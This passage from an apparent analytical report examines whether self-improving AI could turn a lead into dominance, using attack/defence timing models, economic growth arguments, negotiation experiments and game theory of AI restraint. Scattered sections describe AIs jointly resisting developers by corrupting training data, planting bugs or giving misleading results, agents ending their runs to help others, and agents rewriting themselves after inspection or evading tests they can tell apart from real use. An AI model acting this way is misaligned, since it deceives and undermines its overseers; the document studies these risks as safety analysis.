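A doubled pace can mislead, because it can occur without self-amplification. Suppose people and chips alone would add one point to a company's score in every development cycle, and each point gained adds half a point in the next cycle. The company gains 1 point in the first cycle, then 1.5, then 1.75, and its pace levels off at 2 points per cycle, double where it started. Burtsev's reproduction number R is 0.5 in this example, well below the threshold for self-amplification and close to Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of just under 0.6. If R were 1.1, the gains would be 1, 2.1 and 3.3, and would keep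 growing without levelling off.

After two or three cycles of noisy scores, acceleration that compounds can look much like a pace that levels off. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's data are compatible with compounding, but also with a pace that levels off at about twice the old one. Several more cycles would help distinguish them, provided that chip growth stayed steady.

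An experiment would be better still. Researchers could give similar teams the same chips, but give some an older model and others a newer one, and compare their progress. This may no longer be practical, because developers rely on AI so heavily that METR could not run a new randomised trial in which some of them had to work without it.

### How far apart the developers are

Among released models, the leading companies are very close. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.1 164 points. On Anthropic's own version of the index, scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year. If the two scales are comparable, a two-point lead equals about three and a half weeks of progress at that pace, or seven weeks at the pace before October 2025.

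Which company leads depends on the skill being measured. Anthropic's model led 167 to 164 in software engineering, while OpenAI's set a record in mathematics. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in late November, with GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but weak at software engineering. The software score probably matters more for a race in self-improvement.

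These comparisons leave out the models that companies use only internally. Two companies with similar products could be using quite different systems for their research, and the public would find out only when one of them released something. So the small gap between products is good evidence that neither company was far ahead when it trained them, but weaker evidence that neither is far ahead now.

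The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers and trail the leaders by some months. Public comparisons from late 2026 rank these models by score and don't measure the gap in time precisely enough to show whether it has widened since 2025. The question is harder to answer because six months of progress added 7 or 8 points on Anthropic's index before October 2025 and adds 14 or 15 now. An open-weight developer that is still six months behind has therefore kept up with the acceleration, though it is twice as far behind in points. A developer that kept to the old pace would fall nearly six months further behind in a year.

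The gap between the top companies does not appear to have widened much since 2025, judging by how close their released models are. Anthropic's acceleration of 1.9, compared with 1.4 for all developers combined, could mean that it has been gaining on the others, but METR's two explanations would also account for the difference if Anthropic's position had not changed.

### A forecast from 2025

Davidson and Houlden published their forecast in August 2025, before most of these data existed. They gave about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years' progress within a year, and a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years' progress. Both figures apply only once AI can do all AI research without people. The forecast also holds the number of chips fixed, so any acceleration has to come from better software. The size of that acceleration depends on the initial boost from automation, the returns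 to research, and how much room software has left to improve.

The forecast remains untested because full automation has not happened, but full automation looks closer than many experts expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent forecaster of AI progress, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures that AI research will plausibly be close to full automation by the end of 2027. That trend is steep but covers a short period, and the last tasks to be automated may be the ones that need the judgement Epoch AI found lacking.

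The initial boost now looks easier to believe. If Anthropic already moves at 1.9 times its old pace, it would need to reach only 1.6 times its current pace to make three years' worth of progress at the old pace in one year, and about five times its current pace to make ten years' worth. However, this comparison favors the forecast, because Anthropic's current pace still benefits from a growing supply of chips.

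Davidson has since reviewed each stage of the loop. He now thinks that better models add much more research labour than he had assumed, but he is only slightly more optimistic about what extra labour achieves when chips are scarce. The pace of progress roughly doubled without faster growth in chips. He takes this to rule out the strictest views of how much a chip shortage limits progress, though a shortage could still slow progress later. He also raises the possibility that some advances in algorithms may appear only in larger training runs, in which case research would slow down if the runs stopped growing. METR attributes the speed-up to AI. If a new training method explains more of it than METR thinks, the evidence against the strictest views is weaker, though Davidson points out that research effort would then be producing more progress than he had believed.

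He concludes that an intelligence explosion has become moderately more likely and "still could go either way". He expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion.

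## Judge whether a lead turns into dominance

Even if one AI company's progress keeps accelerating and leaves the others behind, the balance of power survives unless the company can use its lead against them. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set out the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, meant "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on what could follow if one country gets powerful AI first, adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely.

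How large a lead dominance requires is open to dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, picture AI capability as a series of numbered levels. An AI at level 30 might be able to dominate rivals at level 15 but not those at level 29. If so, the leader needs a wide gap that lasts long enough to exploit. People who want their country to race often assume instead that at some level an AI can overpower every rival below it, even one just a level behind.

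### Attack time, defence time and lag

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's Lag-Attack-Defense model, whether a lead turns into dominance depends on a comparison of times. The model has two power-seeking AIs, a leader and a follower. Each goes through a take-off, which begins when the AI comes into existence and ends when it is pursuing its goals on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. An attack permanently disables a rival that has no defence in place.

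Let T be the length of the take-off, L the follower's lag, A the time an attack takes and D the time a defence takes. Counting from the start of the leader's take-off, the leader can attack at T + A, and the follower has its defence at L + T + D. The leader therefore wins if

T + A < L + T + D, or more simply A < L + D

The follower's late start favours the leader. If attack and defence take equally long, the follower loses. It also loses whenever its lag is longer than the attack takes, however quickly it can build a defence.

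Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate the chance that the leader wins in two numerical cases. They treat each time as uncertain, with a bell curve around an average. They give no units, but days are a natural reading.

| Average lag | Average attack time | Average defence time | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | Almost 1 |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | About 0.003 |

With the 15-day lag, the follower has its defence ready 12 days before the attack, and the assumed uncertainty is rarely large enough to make the defence late. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. The leading companies' released models are roughly three and a half weeks apart at Anthropic's recent pace. If their most capable AIs were that close, the result would depend heavily on how long an attack takes.

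Research on cybersecurity gives some idea of the other two times. If an attacker and a defender each look for flaws in the defender's software and find only one, they will probably find different ones, and the attack succeeds. A defender that can find and fix nearly every flaw leaves the attacker with nothing to use. So attack has the advantage when both sides invest little, but defence may gain it when both invest a lot. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think it fairly likely that attack is faster than defence, but very capable AI on both sides could shift the advantage towards defence.

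The defenders also benefit when the leader has more rivals. To be the only one left, the leader must beat each rival before that rival's defence is ready, and splitting its resources among them slows each attack. A leader with a 90 per cent chance of beating each of nine rivals would have only a 39 per cent chance of beating them all if the outcomes were independent. They might not be, since the leader could use one flaw to beat every rival that runs the same software.

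An agent may also be unsure whether it is the leader. An attack by the follower works only if A + L < D, which on average is not the case in either numerical example. With the 60-day lag, an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind should therefore put its chance of a successful attack at about one half, even though an agent that knew it was ahead would be almost certain to win. If it is behind, it is also likely to be attacked, so it has more reason to spend its time on defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest keeping AIs uncertain about their rank for this reason. That would be hard to combine with the public capability tests people need to notice a dangerous lead.

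### Where an editable improver enters

Take-off time drops out of the inequality only because the model gives both agents the same one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that each agent could have its own, but they keep the simpler version because it needs fewer estimates. For self-improving agents, the simplification removes the very thing in dispute. An agent that can rewrite its improver may be able to shorten its own take-off. With separate take-off times, the leader wins if

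leader's take-off + A < L + follower's take-off + D

If the lag is still 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 3, but the leader's take-off lasts 40 days and the follower's 60, the leader can attack on day 70 (40 + 30). The follower's defence isn't ready until day 78 (15 + 60 + 3), so the leader now wins. If the take-off times are known exactly and the other times are as uncertain as before, the leader's chance of winning rises from 0.003 to about 0.97.

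A smaller difference would have been enough, because the leader breaks even when its take-off is 12 days shorter than the follower's. An agent facing a 60-day take-off therefore needs to cut it by only a fifth. A shorter take-off can also help the follower. If the follower takes 40 days and the leader takes 60, the follower finishes on day 55, five days before the leader. Knowing which agent started first, and by how much, is therefore not enough to tell which will be in a position to attack.

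The model also treats a finished defence as permanent. A leader that keeps improving might break a defence that was good enough when the follower built it. In Bostrom's example, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where its own work drives most of its improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start becomes strongly superintelligent in month 12, while its rival's own work doesn't drive most of its improvement until month 15. The lag is six months throughout, but for a while the difference in ability is enormous. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave out this difference because attacks in their model succeed or fail on timing alone, and they agree that it would matter if success depended on relative capability.

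### Armed states and physical limits

Disabling a rival AI may mostly require breaking into computers, but defeating a country that way is much harder. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that a lead in AI would be enough to defeat even a country. Supporters of this view expect the leader's automated research to widen its advantage until nobody can catch up. They expect the leader to then develop drone swarms, missile defences and cyberweapons that can disable an enemy's means of retaliation, which would let it force every other AI programme to stop with little harm to itself.

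Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to turning a lead in AI into dominance. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not give any state a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. Nobody can test such a strike under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, vary its movements at random, keep its control systems off any network and find other ways to deliver its weapons. Perfect missile defence is just as hard to achieve, because a shield that stopped each of 200 warheads with 99 per cent reliability would still let at least one through 87 per cent of the time, assuming independent failures. Fearon concludes that even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

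His argument seems right for the near future, since more intelligence doesn't make an untested plan safe when a single failure could destroy a city. But it applies only to states with secure nuclear forces, not to companies, most countries or the leading state's own citizens. It is also about conquest, and a nuclear threat is a poor way to stop a rival from slowly taking over world markets.

Manufacturing also limits a leader's advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies suggesting that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Turning better designs into deployed weapons takes time, especially if robotics lags behind software. Rivals can also try to steal the leader's model. AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, and only level five would stop a determined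 effort by a leading state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise reports the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. However, a leader could use its own AI to improve its security, and a thief needs the skill to use and improve what it steals.

Another reason Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a state would gain a decisive advantage from an intelligence explosion is that its leaders might lose control of the AI. This is a good argument against racing, but it is much less reassuring about the balance of power, because an AI that escaped human control could itself become dominant.

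### Dominance without an attack

A leader might become dominant without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether a country could grow until it produced nearly all of the world's output. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more of them, which produce more output. Growth might then speed up as an economy gets larger, as in the growth equation with n above 1, and the largest economy would extend its lead. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect advanced AI to speed up growth significantly.

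Countries that trade extensively grow together, so they count as a single economy. The United States, with about 25 per cent of world output, therefore could not outgrow a bloc of all other countries. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output at the start. If n is 2, a bloc that starts with 60 per cent has 86 per cent when its output has grown tenfold and 98 per cent when it has grown a hundredfold. The United States and its allies already have more than half. Davidson thinks the United States might pass half alone, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be about 73 per cent.

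No country is self-sufficient, though. Making advanced chips takes specialised firms in many countries, and a country that cut itself off would have to rediscover what each of them knows. Davidson replies that if a break in trade cut every country's output by two-thirds, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could outgrow the others. It might also use the threat of a break to get trade terms that preserve its lead. This argument holds only if the break hurts both sides about equally. A country that led in AI but depended on foreign machines to make its chips could lose far more than its rivals.

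The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that the technology would spread to other countries. AI can supply thinking, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside whichever country leads. Competing AI companies would have strong reasons to sell their services abroad. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build a new kind of robot, and Germany would then have both the robots and the knowledge to make them. The American government could forbid such sales, but its companies would lose a lot of revenue. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology. He thinks the most likely way this would happen is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

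Copying may be too slow to help followers if only the leader has the best AI. Suppose the leader develops technology at 100 times the normal speed, and foreign engineers need six months to take a new product apart and learn to make it. In those six months, the leader makes progress that would once have taken 50 years. Spying would also become harder, because AIs would replace employees, who can leak secrets or take them to a new job. But followers would have AIs of their own, and copying a working product should be easier than inventing it. Whether copying is fast enough depends on how far the followers' AI trails the leader's and whether they can buy access to better AI.

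A bloc might also hesitate because of the precedent it would set. If 51 of 100 equal members join together and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may prefer a rule against forming such blocs. Davidson doubts this worry would stop a bloc with a strong shared ideology, or a single country whose government can keep its regions and companies from breaking away.

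Economic dominance could still be temporary. The leader would eventually run out of technologies to discover, and the others would catch up. Davidson suggests that a leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, where far more energy is available, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim much more than 60 per cent of those resources, especially if others anticipated the attempt.

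Davidson considers it unlikely but plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined before a competitor or a government ended the monopoly. The world has about 400 trillion dollars of productive capital. A company that started with 1 trillion and doubled it every month would have 512 trillion after nine months. If its capital doubled once a year, Davidson's original estimate for the period just after AI matches people at every task, it would need more than eight and a half years to pass 400 trillion. He has since said that faster doubling looks more plausible if a burst of software progress comes first.

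### What stronger models gain in negotiations

A more capable agent can also gain at others' expense more gently, through ordinary deals. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), AI models haggled over real products, from electronics to houses. The seller knew the wholesale cost and the buyer had a budget. The study compared sales between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, with sales in which a weaker model took one side. Weaker sellers received about 9.5 per cent less on average, and the worst of them, GPT-3.5, received 14 per cent less. Weaker buyers paid up to about 2 per cent more.

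Losses of this size can matter a great deal to a business. A shop with a 10 per cent profit margin would lose nearly all its profit if its prices fell by 9.5 per cent. Some weak models also broke their instructions. The smallest Qwen model in the main comparison went over its budget in almost 12 per cent of cases.

People represented by a weaker AI may not notice that they are getting worse deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. The company ran four versions of the market at once, and in two of them each person had an even chance of getting the small Haiku 4.5 model instead of the more capable Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, with an average price of about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while in another version Haiku sold it to the same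 buyer for $38. Yet participants gave the two models' deals almost identical fairness ratings. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Although this was a small trial with volunteers, the result is worrying for any coalition that has to notice a leader's growth.

A larger experiment suggests that capability poorly predicts which side gets the better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. More capable models created more value and made fewer serious mistakes. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest group never did. But Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to top models from the other companies.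 The split depended mostly on how patient each side was instructed to be, which explained 90 per cent of the variation that the experiment produced.

Models may also fail to use the advantages they have. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave some negotiators a good alternative to a deal and plenty of time, and others a poor alternative and a deadline. Most models ignored the difference, and they tended to concede more from a strong position than from a weak one.

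These experiments are better evidence about today's markets than about domination. All of the models were old by December 2026, and the gaps between them may be small compared with the gap that rapid self-improvement could create. The rules of each experiment also protected the weaker side. It could refuse an offer, and its opponent could not hack its computers, hide new abilities or take the goods by force. An agent that could break these rules would have less need to bargain.

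### Time, coalitions and division

Among people, intelligence is only loosely related to political or economic power, partly because gaining power takes time. Elections happen every few years, companies need time to win customers, and factories take time to build. An AI with a three-month lead would have to finish taking power before its rivals caught up, so it would probably depend on something fast, such as a cyberattack on their laboratories. Slower methods become realistic if the lead lasts for years. One way to judge a predicted takeover is to estimate how long each step would take and compare the total with the length of the lead.

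Rivals can also combine against a leader, as in the three-agent example. But the dominant party can itself be a coalition, like Davidson's trading bloc. Once a group of allies has more than half of world output, the countries left outside cannot restore the balance by joining forces.

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* makes the broader objection that no agent could rule the world for long because none could stay united. A ruler of that size would need specialised parts with interests of their own. Outside enemies give such parts a reason to cooperate, but once those enemies were gone, the parts would start to compete with one another. The essay also points out that researchers spent twenty years trying and failing to find a mathematical design for an agent that would provably keep its values and its unity.

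That failure is weak evidence, since an agent can hold together for a long time without a proof that it will. Copies of a single model might also have fewer conflicting interests than the ministries and armies of a human empire. The objection counts against any claim that dominance would last forever. But a split might not help the agents that lost, because the factions could divide the world among themselves without giving any of it back.

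## Check whether agents would hold back, alone or by agreement

A lead threatens the balance only if an agent builds it and then uses it. An agent might choose not to grow, or the agents might agree on terms that suit everyone better than a fight. Most writers on AI risk expect an AI that can improve itself to do so as fast as it can, because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

### Why an AI might not want a stronger successor

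In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues the opposite. He claims that an AI has reason to fear a stronger successor, just as people do, and that most AIs able to improve themselves will see this danger before they know how to remove it. He adds that such AIs could cooperate to prevent a race that none of them wants. This argument doesn't require AIs to feel anything, only to act to protect their goals.

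Suppose an AI that makes paperclips builds a more capable AI and tells it to collect steel. The new AI may begin by dismantling the first one's hardware for its steel. Giving the new AI the same goal as the first doesn't necessarily help. If each AI gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the new AI is a stronger competitor for the same metal.

Even training both AIs with the same scoring rule would not solve the problem, because an AI can learn a goal that differs from the rule, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training, there were always more chests than keys. When researchers moved the AI to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, although half of them were useless. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending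 metal, while a successor trained under the same rule might come to value casting it. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would lose resources to something it doesn't value. The first AI can't simply copy its goals into the successor, because they are spread across billions of weights that neither it nor its developers can fully read.

Whether such an AI holds back depends on the order in which it gains three capabilities: improving itself, recognising the risk from a successor with other goals, and aligning a successor, which means making sure it shares the AI's goals. Salib rates the danger of each possible order.

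| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without pausing | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
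| Align, improve, recognise | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AIs to recognise the risk of self-improvement first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later solve alignment. To recognise the risk, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself, it also needs advanced research skill. There are many more ways to build a capable AI than to build a capable AI with particular goals, so research will probably find unsafe improvements before safe ones. People fit the same pattern, since most can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at around human-level ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

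In all three high-danger orders, alignment comes before recognition. That is likely only if alignment is easy enough to achieve without looking for it. If it is that easy, people would probably achieve it too.

An earlier economic model, from Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), reached a similar conclusion. In the model, any agent can seize everything that a weaker one owns, and an AI whose goal is to make paperclips starts with no power. Gans assumed that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in it. Such a specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI, so it could take all the resources and leave none for paperclips. The paperclip AI therefore never switches it on.

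However, the AI does switch on research specialists, because they have no power to take anything. Gans's result limits an AI's power but not its capability, and a company or state that owned such an AI could use the research to gain power for itself. Salib considers Gans's assumptions debatable. Salib's own argument doesn't need the assumption about specialists, and it also covers an AI that retrains itself.

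### Where the reluctance runs out

The argument applies only to an AI that cares what happens after the change. The AI need not want to survive, since one that values only paperclips still loses if its successor values something else. But an AI that cares only about finishing its current task will train a better model if that is the task. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the game theorist Vincent Conitzer describes asking a commercial AI, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could. It did so from that one prompt, then worked on improving the result when he asked. The new model was far too weak to threaten its maker, so this is only weak evidence that AIs won't hold back. Stronger evidence is that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code while the company's progress speeds up. People still direct that work, so this doesn't refute Salib's prediction, but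 the plateau he predicted has not appeared.

An AI may also care about more than its own running copy. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. This supports Salib's claim that AIs can cooperate, but it also suggests that they may not protect themselves as a person would.

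An AI has nothing to fear from a successor that shares its goals, and Salib accepts that it might gladly make way for one. It could create such a successor by improving itself without changing its goals. Salib considers two ways for an AI to grow without retraining. Running more copies could create competitors if each copy values only its own output, and building faster hardware would require conspicuous steps, perhaps including a chip factory. Editing the scaffold avoids both problems. It leaves the weights fixed, so the goals they contain should mostly carry over. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved considerably this way.

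An AI also doesn't need to be certain that a change will preserve its goals before making it. If it thinks a small change has a 2 per cent chance of altering its goals, it may accept that risk for a modest gain in ability. After twenty such changes, there is about a one in three chance that at least one has altered its goals. An AI with a fast-growing rival has even more reason to accept the risk, because failing to improve is also dangerous.

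Finally, developers can order the improvement. Salib concedes that people could build stronger AI regardless of what existing AIs prefer. He suggests that a few capable AIs might resist together by corrupting training data, planting bugs or producing misleading results. The AIs would have a motive to resist, because developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. But people could hardly rely on this restraint, because it would come from AIs that were already deceiving them.

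### The developers' own choice

For now, the decision lies mostly with companies and governments. Conitzer models this decision as a game between two of them. A side that starts recursive self-improvement gains 1, and its programme does expected damage r to both sides. If neither starts, both get 0. He considers one case in which a second programme adds as much damage as the first and another in which it adds none, perhaps because the technology will ruin either everyone or nobody. The table shows what follows from his payoffs.

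| Damage r | Second programme doubles the damage | Second programme adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
| 0.75 | Both start and both lose | Both start and both gain |
| 1.5 | Neither starts | Either both start or neither does |

When r is 0.75 and the damage doubles, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by starting, but both do better if neither starts than if both do. Neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless somebody enforces it.

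When r is 1.5 and a second programme adds no damage, each side will hold back if it is confident that the other will too. Conitzer compares the two sides to neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't. But if one does, the whole house is already at risk, so the other might as well enjoy candles too. He thinks AI falls somewhere between the two cases.

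These payoffs leave out the value of a lead. Suppose a side that starts alone gains an extra 1 from its lead, and the other side loses 1. With r at 1.5 and damage that doubles when both start, a side that starts alone now gets 0.5 instead of −0.5. A side that stays out while the other starts gets −2.5, compared with −2 if it joins in. Both sides therefore start and get −2, when they could have had 0 if neither had started. Competition for power can make it rational to race at a level of risk that would otherwise stop both sides.

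### Why a bargain that both sides prefer can fail

Two sides in that position would both gain from an agreement, as would the sides in most wars. Why, then, would intelligent, rational agents act in a way that leaves them all worse off than they could be? In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls this the inefficiency puzzle of war. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell developed an answer, and Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies it to AI.

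In their model, as in Salib and Goldstein's legal argument, war is a lottery that destroys value. A deal can be better for both sides because it avoids that loss.

Bargaining can fail because the sides disagree about who would win. If each believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning the disputed resource, and expects losses from fighting equal to 10 per cent of the resource's value, each expects a net 60 per cent from war. No split can give them both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI, because its capabilities are hard to measure and a war between people and AI would have no precedent. Better measurement of those capabilities would help reduce the disagreement.

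It would not help with a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot bind itself to keep it. Commitment problems can lead to war even if both sides know all the facts.

### A worked case

Suppose the disputed resource yields 1 in each of four equal periods, and a war now would settle who gets it in all four. The declining side has an even chance of winning now, and fighting would reduce its return by 0.1 a period. War therefore gives it an expected 0.4 a period, or 1.6 in total, and the rising side can expect the same. If they shared the resource equally in peace, each would get 2.0.

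But from the second period on, the declining side's chance of winning falls to 0.1. War would then bring it 0.1 minus 0.1, or nothing, so the rising side could keep everything without provoking a fight. While the balance is even, the most the rising side can hand over is the first period's entire yield, worth 1.0. That is less than 1.6, so the declining side does better to attack now.

The rising side would willingly promise more. If it gave the declining side everything in the first period and 0.3 in each later one, the declining side would get 1.9 and the rising side 2.1, and both would do better than in a war. But once the rising side was strong, it could stop giving, and the declining side couldn't make it continue. Both sides know this in advance, so no promise made today can prevent the war.

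The outcome would be different if power shifted gradually. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning falls in even steps, from 0.5 to about 0.37, 0.23 and finally 0.1. In the second period, it could expect about 0.27 a period from war, or 0.8 over the three periods left. To avoid a fight, the rising side would have to leave the declining side at least that much, and could give it up to 1.0 more in the first period. The total of 1.8 is more than the 1.6 the declining side could expect from fighting at once, so the two sides can make a deal. Goldstein cites Fearon's general finding that rational sides may be able to avoid war by bargaining when power shifts continuously.

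How sudden a shift is depends on how long the sides need to notice it and agree on new terms. If an agent can rewrite its improver and double its growth rate between two rounds of talks, the others face something like the sudden shift in the example.

### Growing AI as a shift in power

Goldstein expects AI systems to gain power relative to humanity because models improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear abruptly as models grow, and recursive self-improvement could speed up these gains. People would then have a reason to attack while they could still win, and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first. States have acted on similar reasoning, as when Israel attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

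Some of the most obvious compromises are unstable because they shift power. If people allowed an AI a limited amount of self-improvement, it would be stronger at the next round of talks and could demand more. If the AI accepted an off switch, people would gain power in the same way. Goldstein compares such cases to a dispute over high ground, where whoever gets the territory can use it to win the next dispute.

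Like the legal argument, his analysis covers only AIs of moderate power. Although he writes about conflict between AI and humanity, the same logic applies to two companies or two states. *Law-Following AI 3*, a forum post, gives the example of two leading countries that agree to share the economic gains from advanced AI instead of racing. Such a deal requires the country that comes out ahead to pay the other, even if it could by then refuse. The post argues that these promises are harder to believe if AIs that carry out their owners' wishes will have incentives to break the law.

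Goldstein's main remedy is to cap the growth of AI capabilities and rule out recursive self-improvement. Deterrence or verified limits might also make a stronger state keep its word. An AI might have another option, which is to show others the program that will make its decisions.

### Agents that read each other's code

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other before it acts. Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. Ordinary players both defect, because defecting gives each a higher score whatever the other does.

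Suppose that each player submits a program that cooperates only if the other program is an exact copy of it. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. A pair of programs that neither player can gain by switching from alone is called a program equilibrium.

Exact matching is fragile because a single different character ends the cooperation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that search for proofs instead. One of them, DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", reads its opponent's code and looks for a proof, up to a set length, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent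 can exploit it.

Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to lead to an endless regress. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and academics what would happen, around 95 per cent guessed that the search for a proof would fail and the program would defect.

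The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. According to the theorem, a proof system can prove a statement whenever it can show that the statement would be true if the system could prove it. "Both programs cooperate" is such a statement, because a short enough proof of it would make both programs cooperate. By the same logic, two programs that each cooperate unless they find a proof that the other defects will defect against each other, even though their rule sounds friendlier than DUPOC's.

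Duclaux and colleagues checked results of this kind by computer and then simulated populations of eight types of program, in which the more successful types became more common. In their main analysis, every population ended up fully cooperative. Salib relies on this research to argue that AIs could jointly resist a race, since they might show one another their code.

### What the right to rewrite undoes

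A proof about a program applies only to the version that the other side read. If an agent rewrites itself between the inspection and its decision, the proof no longer describes the program that makes the decision. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent could show a cooperative program, replace it with one that defects, and get 3 instead of 2. The other side can foresee this and defect too, which leaves both with 0.

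A theorem from Duclaux and colleagues helps show how general the problem is. It assumes that both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes. If each player picks a single program, the only stable outcome is that of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. The theorem covers a single exchange between fixed programs, but secretly rewriting a program after inspection has the same effect, because the other side cannot respond to a change it doesn't see.

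Self-modification can also help agents make promises. Critch and colleagues point out that institutions, or software able to repair itself, could build a commitment into their own structure and then reveal the change. The commitment is worth little if the agent can later remove it, so the program must accept a new version of itself only if that version would also keep the promise and place the same restriction on its own successors. The other side then needs a proof that covers every version the program could become. In the four-period case, a rising side that could bind its later versions to hand over 0.3 a period would prevent the war.

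Before relying on such a promise, the other side would have to verify that the program it read is the one running, and that it will stay in control for as long as the promise lasts. It would also have to verify that the agent has no other way to act. A company could leave its promise-keeping AI untouched and train a second one without the promise, or its engineers could restore an older version from a backup. The other side would also have to understand what it reads, but today's models consist of billions of weights, and nobody can prove from them that a model will keep such a broad promise.

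Testing an agent's behaviour is more practical than proof, but Duclaux and colleagues note that an agent can change its behaviour undetected in any situation the tests don't cover. Tests can therefore deter cheating only if the agent can't distinguish them from real situations.

The leader may also lose its lead if it opens its code to inspection. A rival that can read the whole program can copy the improver and look for security flaws. The leader therefore has the most to lose by proving that it will keep its promise to hold back, even though its promise matters most.

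If an AI could bind its successors, agreements would be more reliable, but the case that AIs will hold back on their own would be weaker. Gans acknowledges that his result fails if an AI can bind the AI it becomes to its original goals, because it can then pursue power without creating a rival. Anyone who counts on both kinds of restraint has to explain how an AI could bind its successors to a treaty but not to its own goals. One possible answer is that a treaty can be a short written rule, while an AI may have goals that nobody, including the AI, knows how to write down.

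## Oversee each change the system makes to itself

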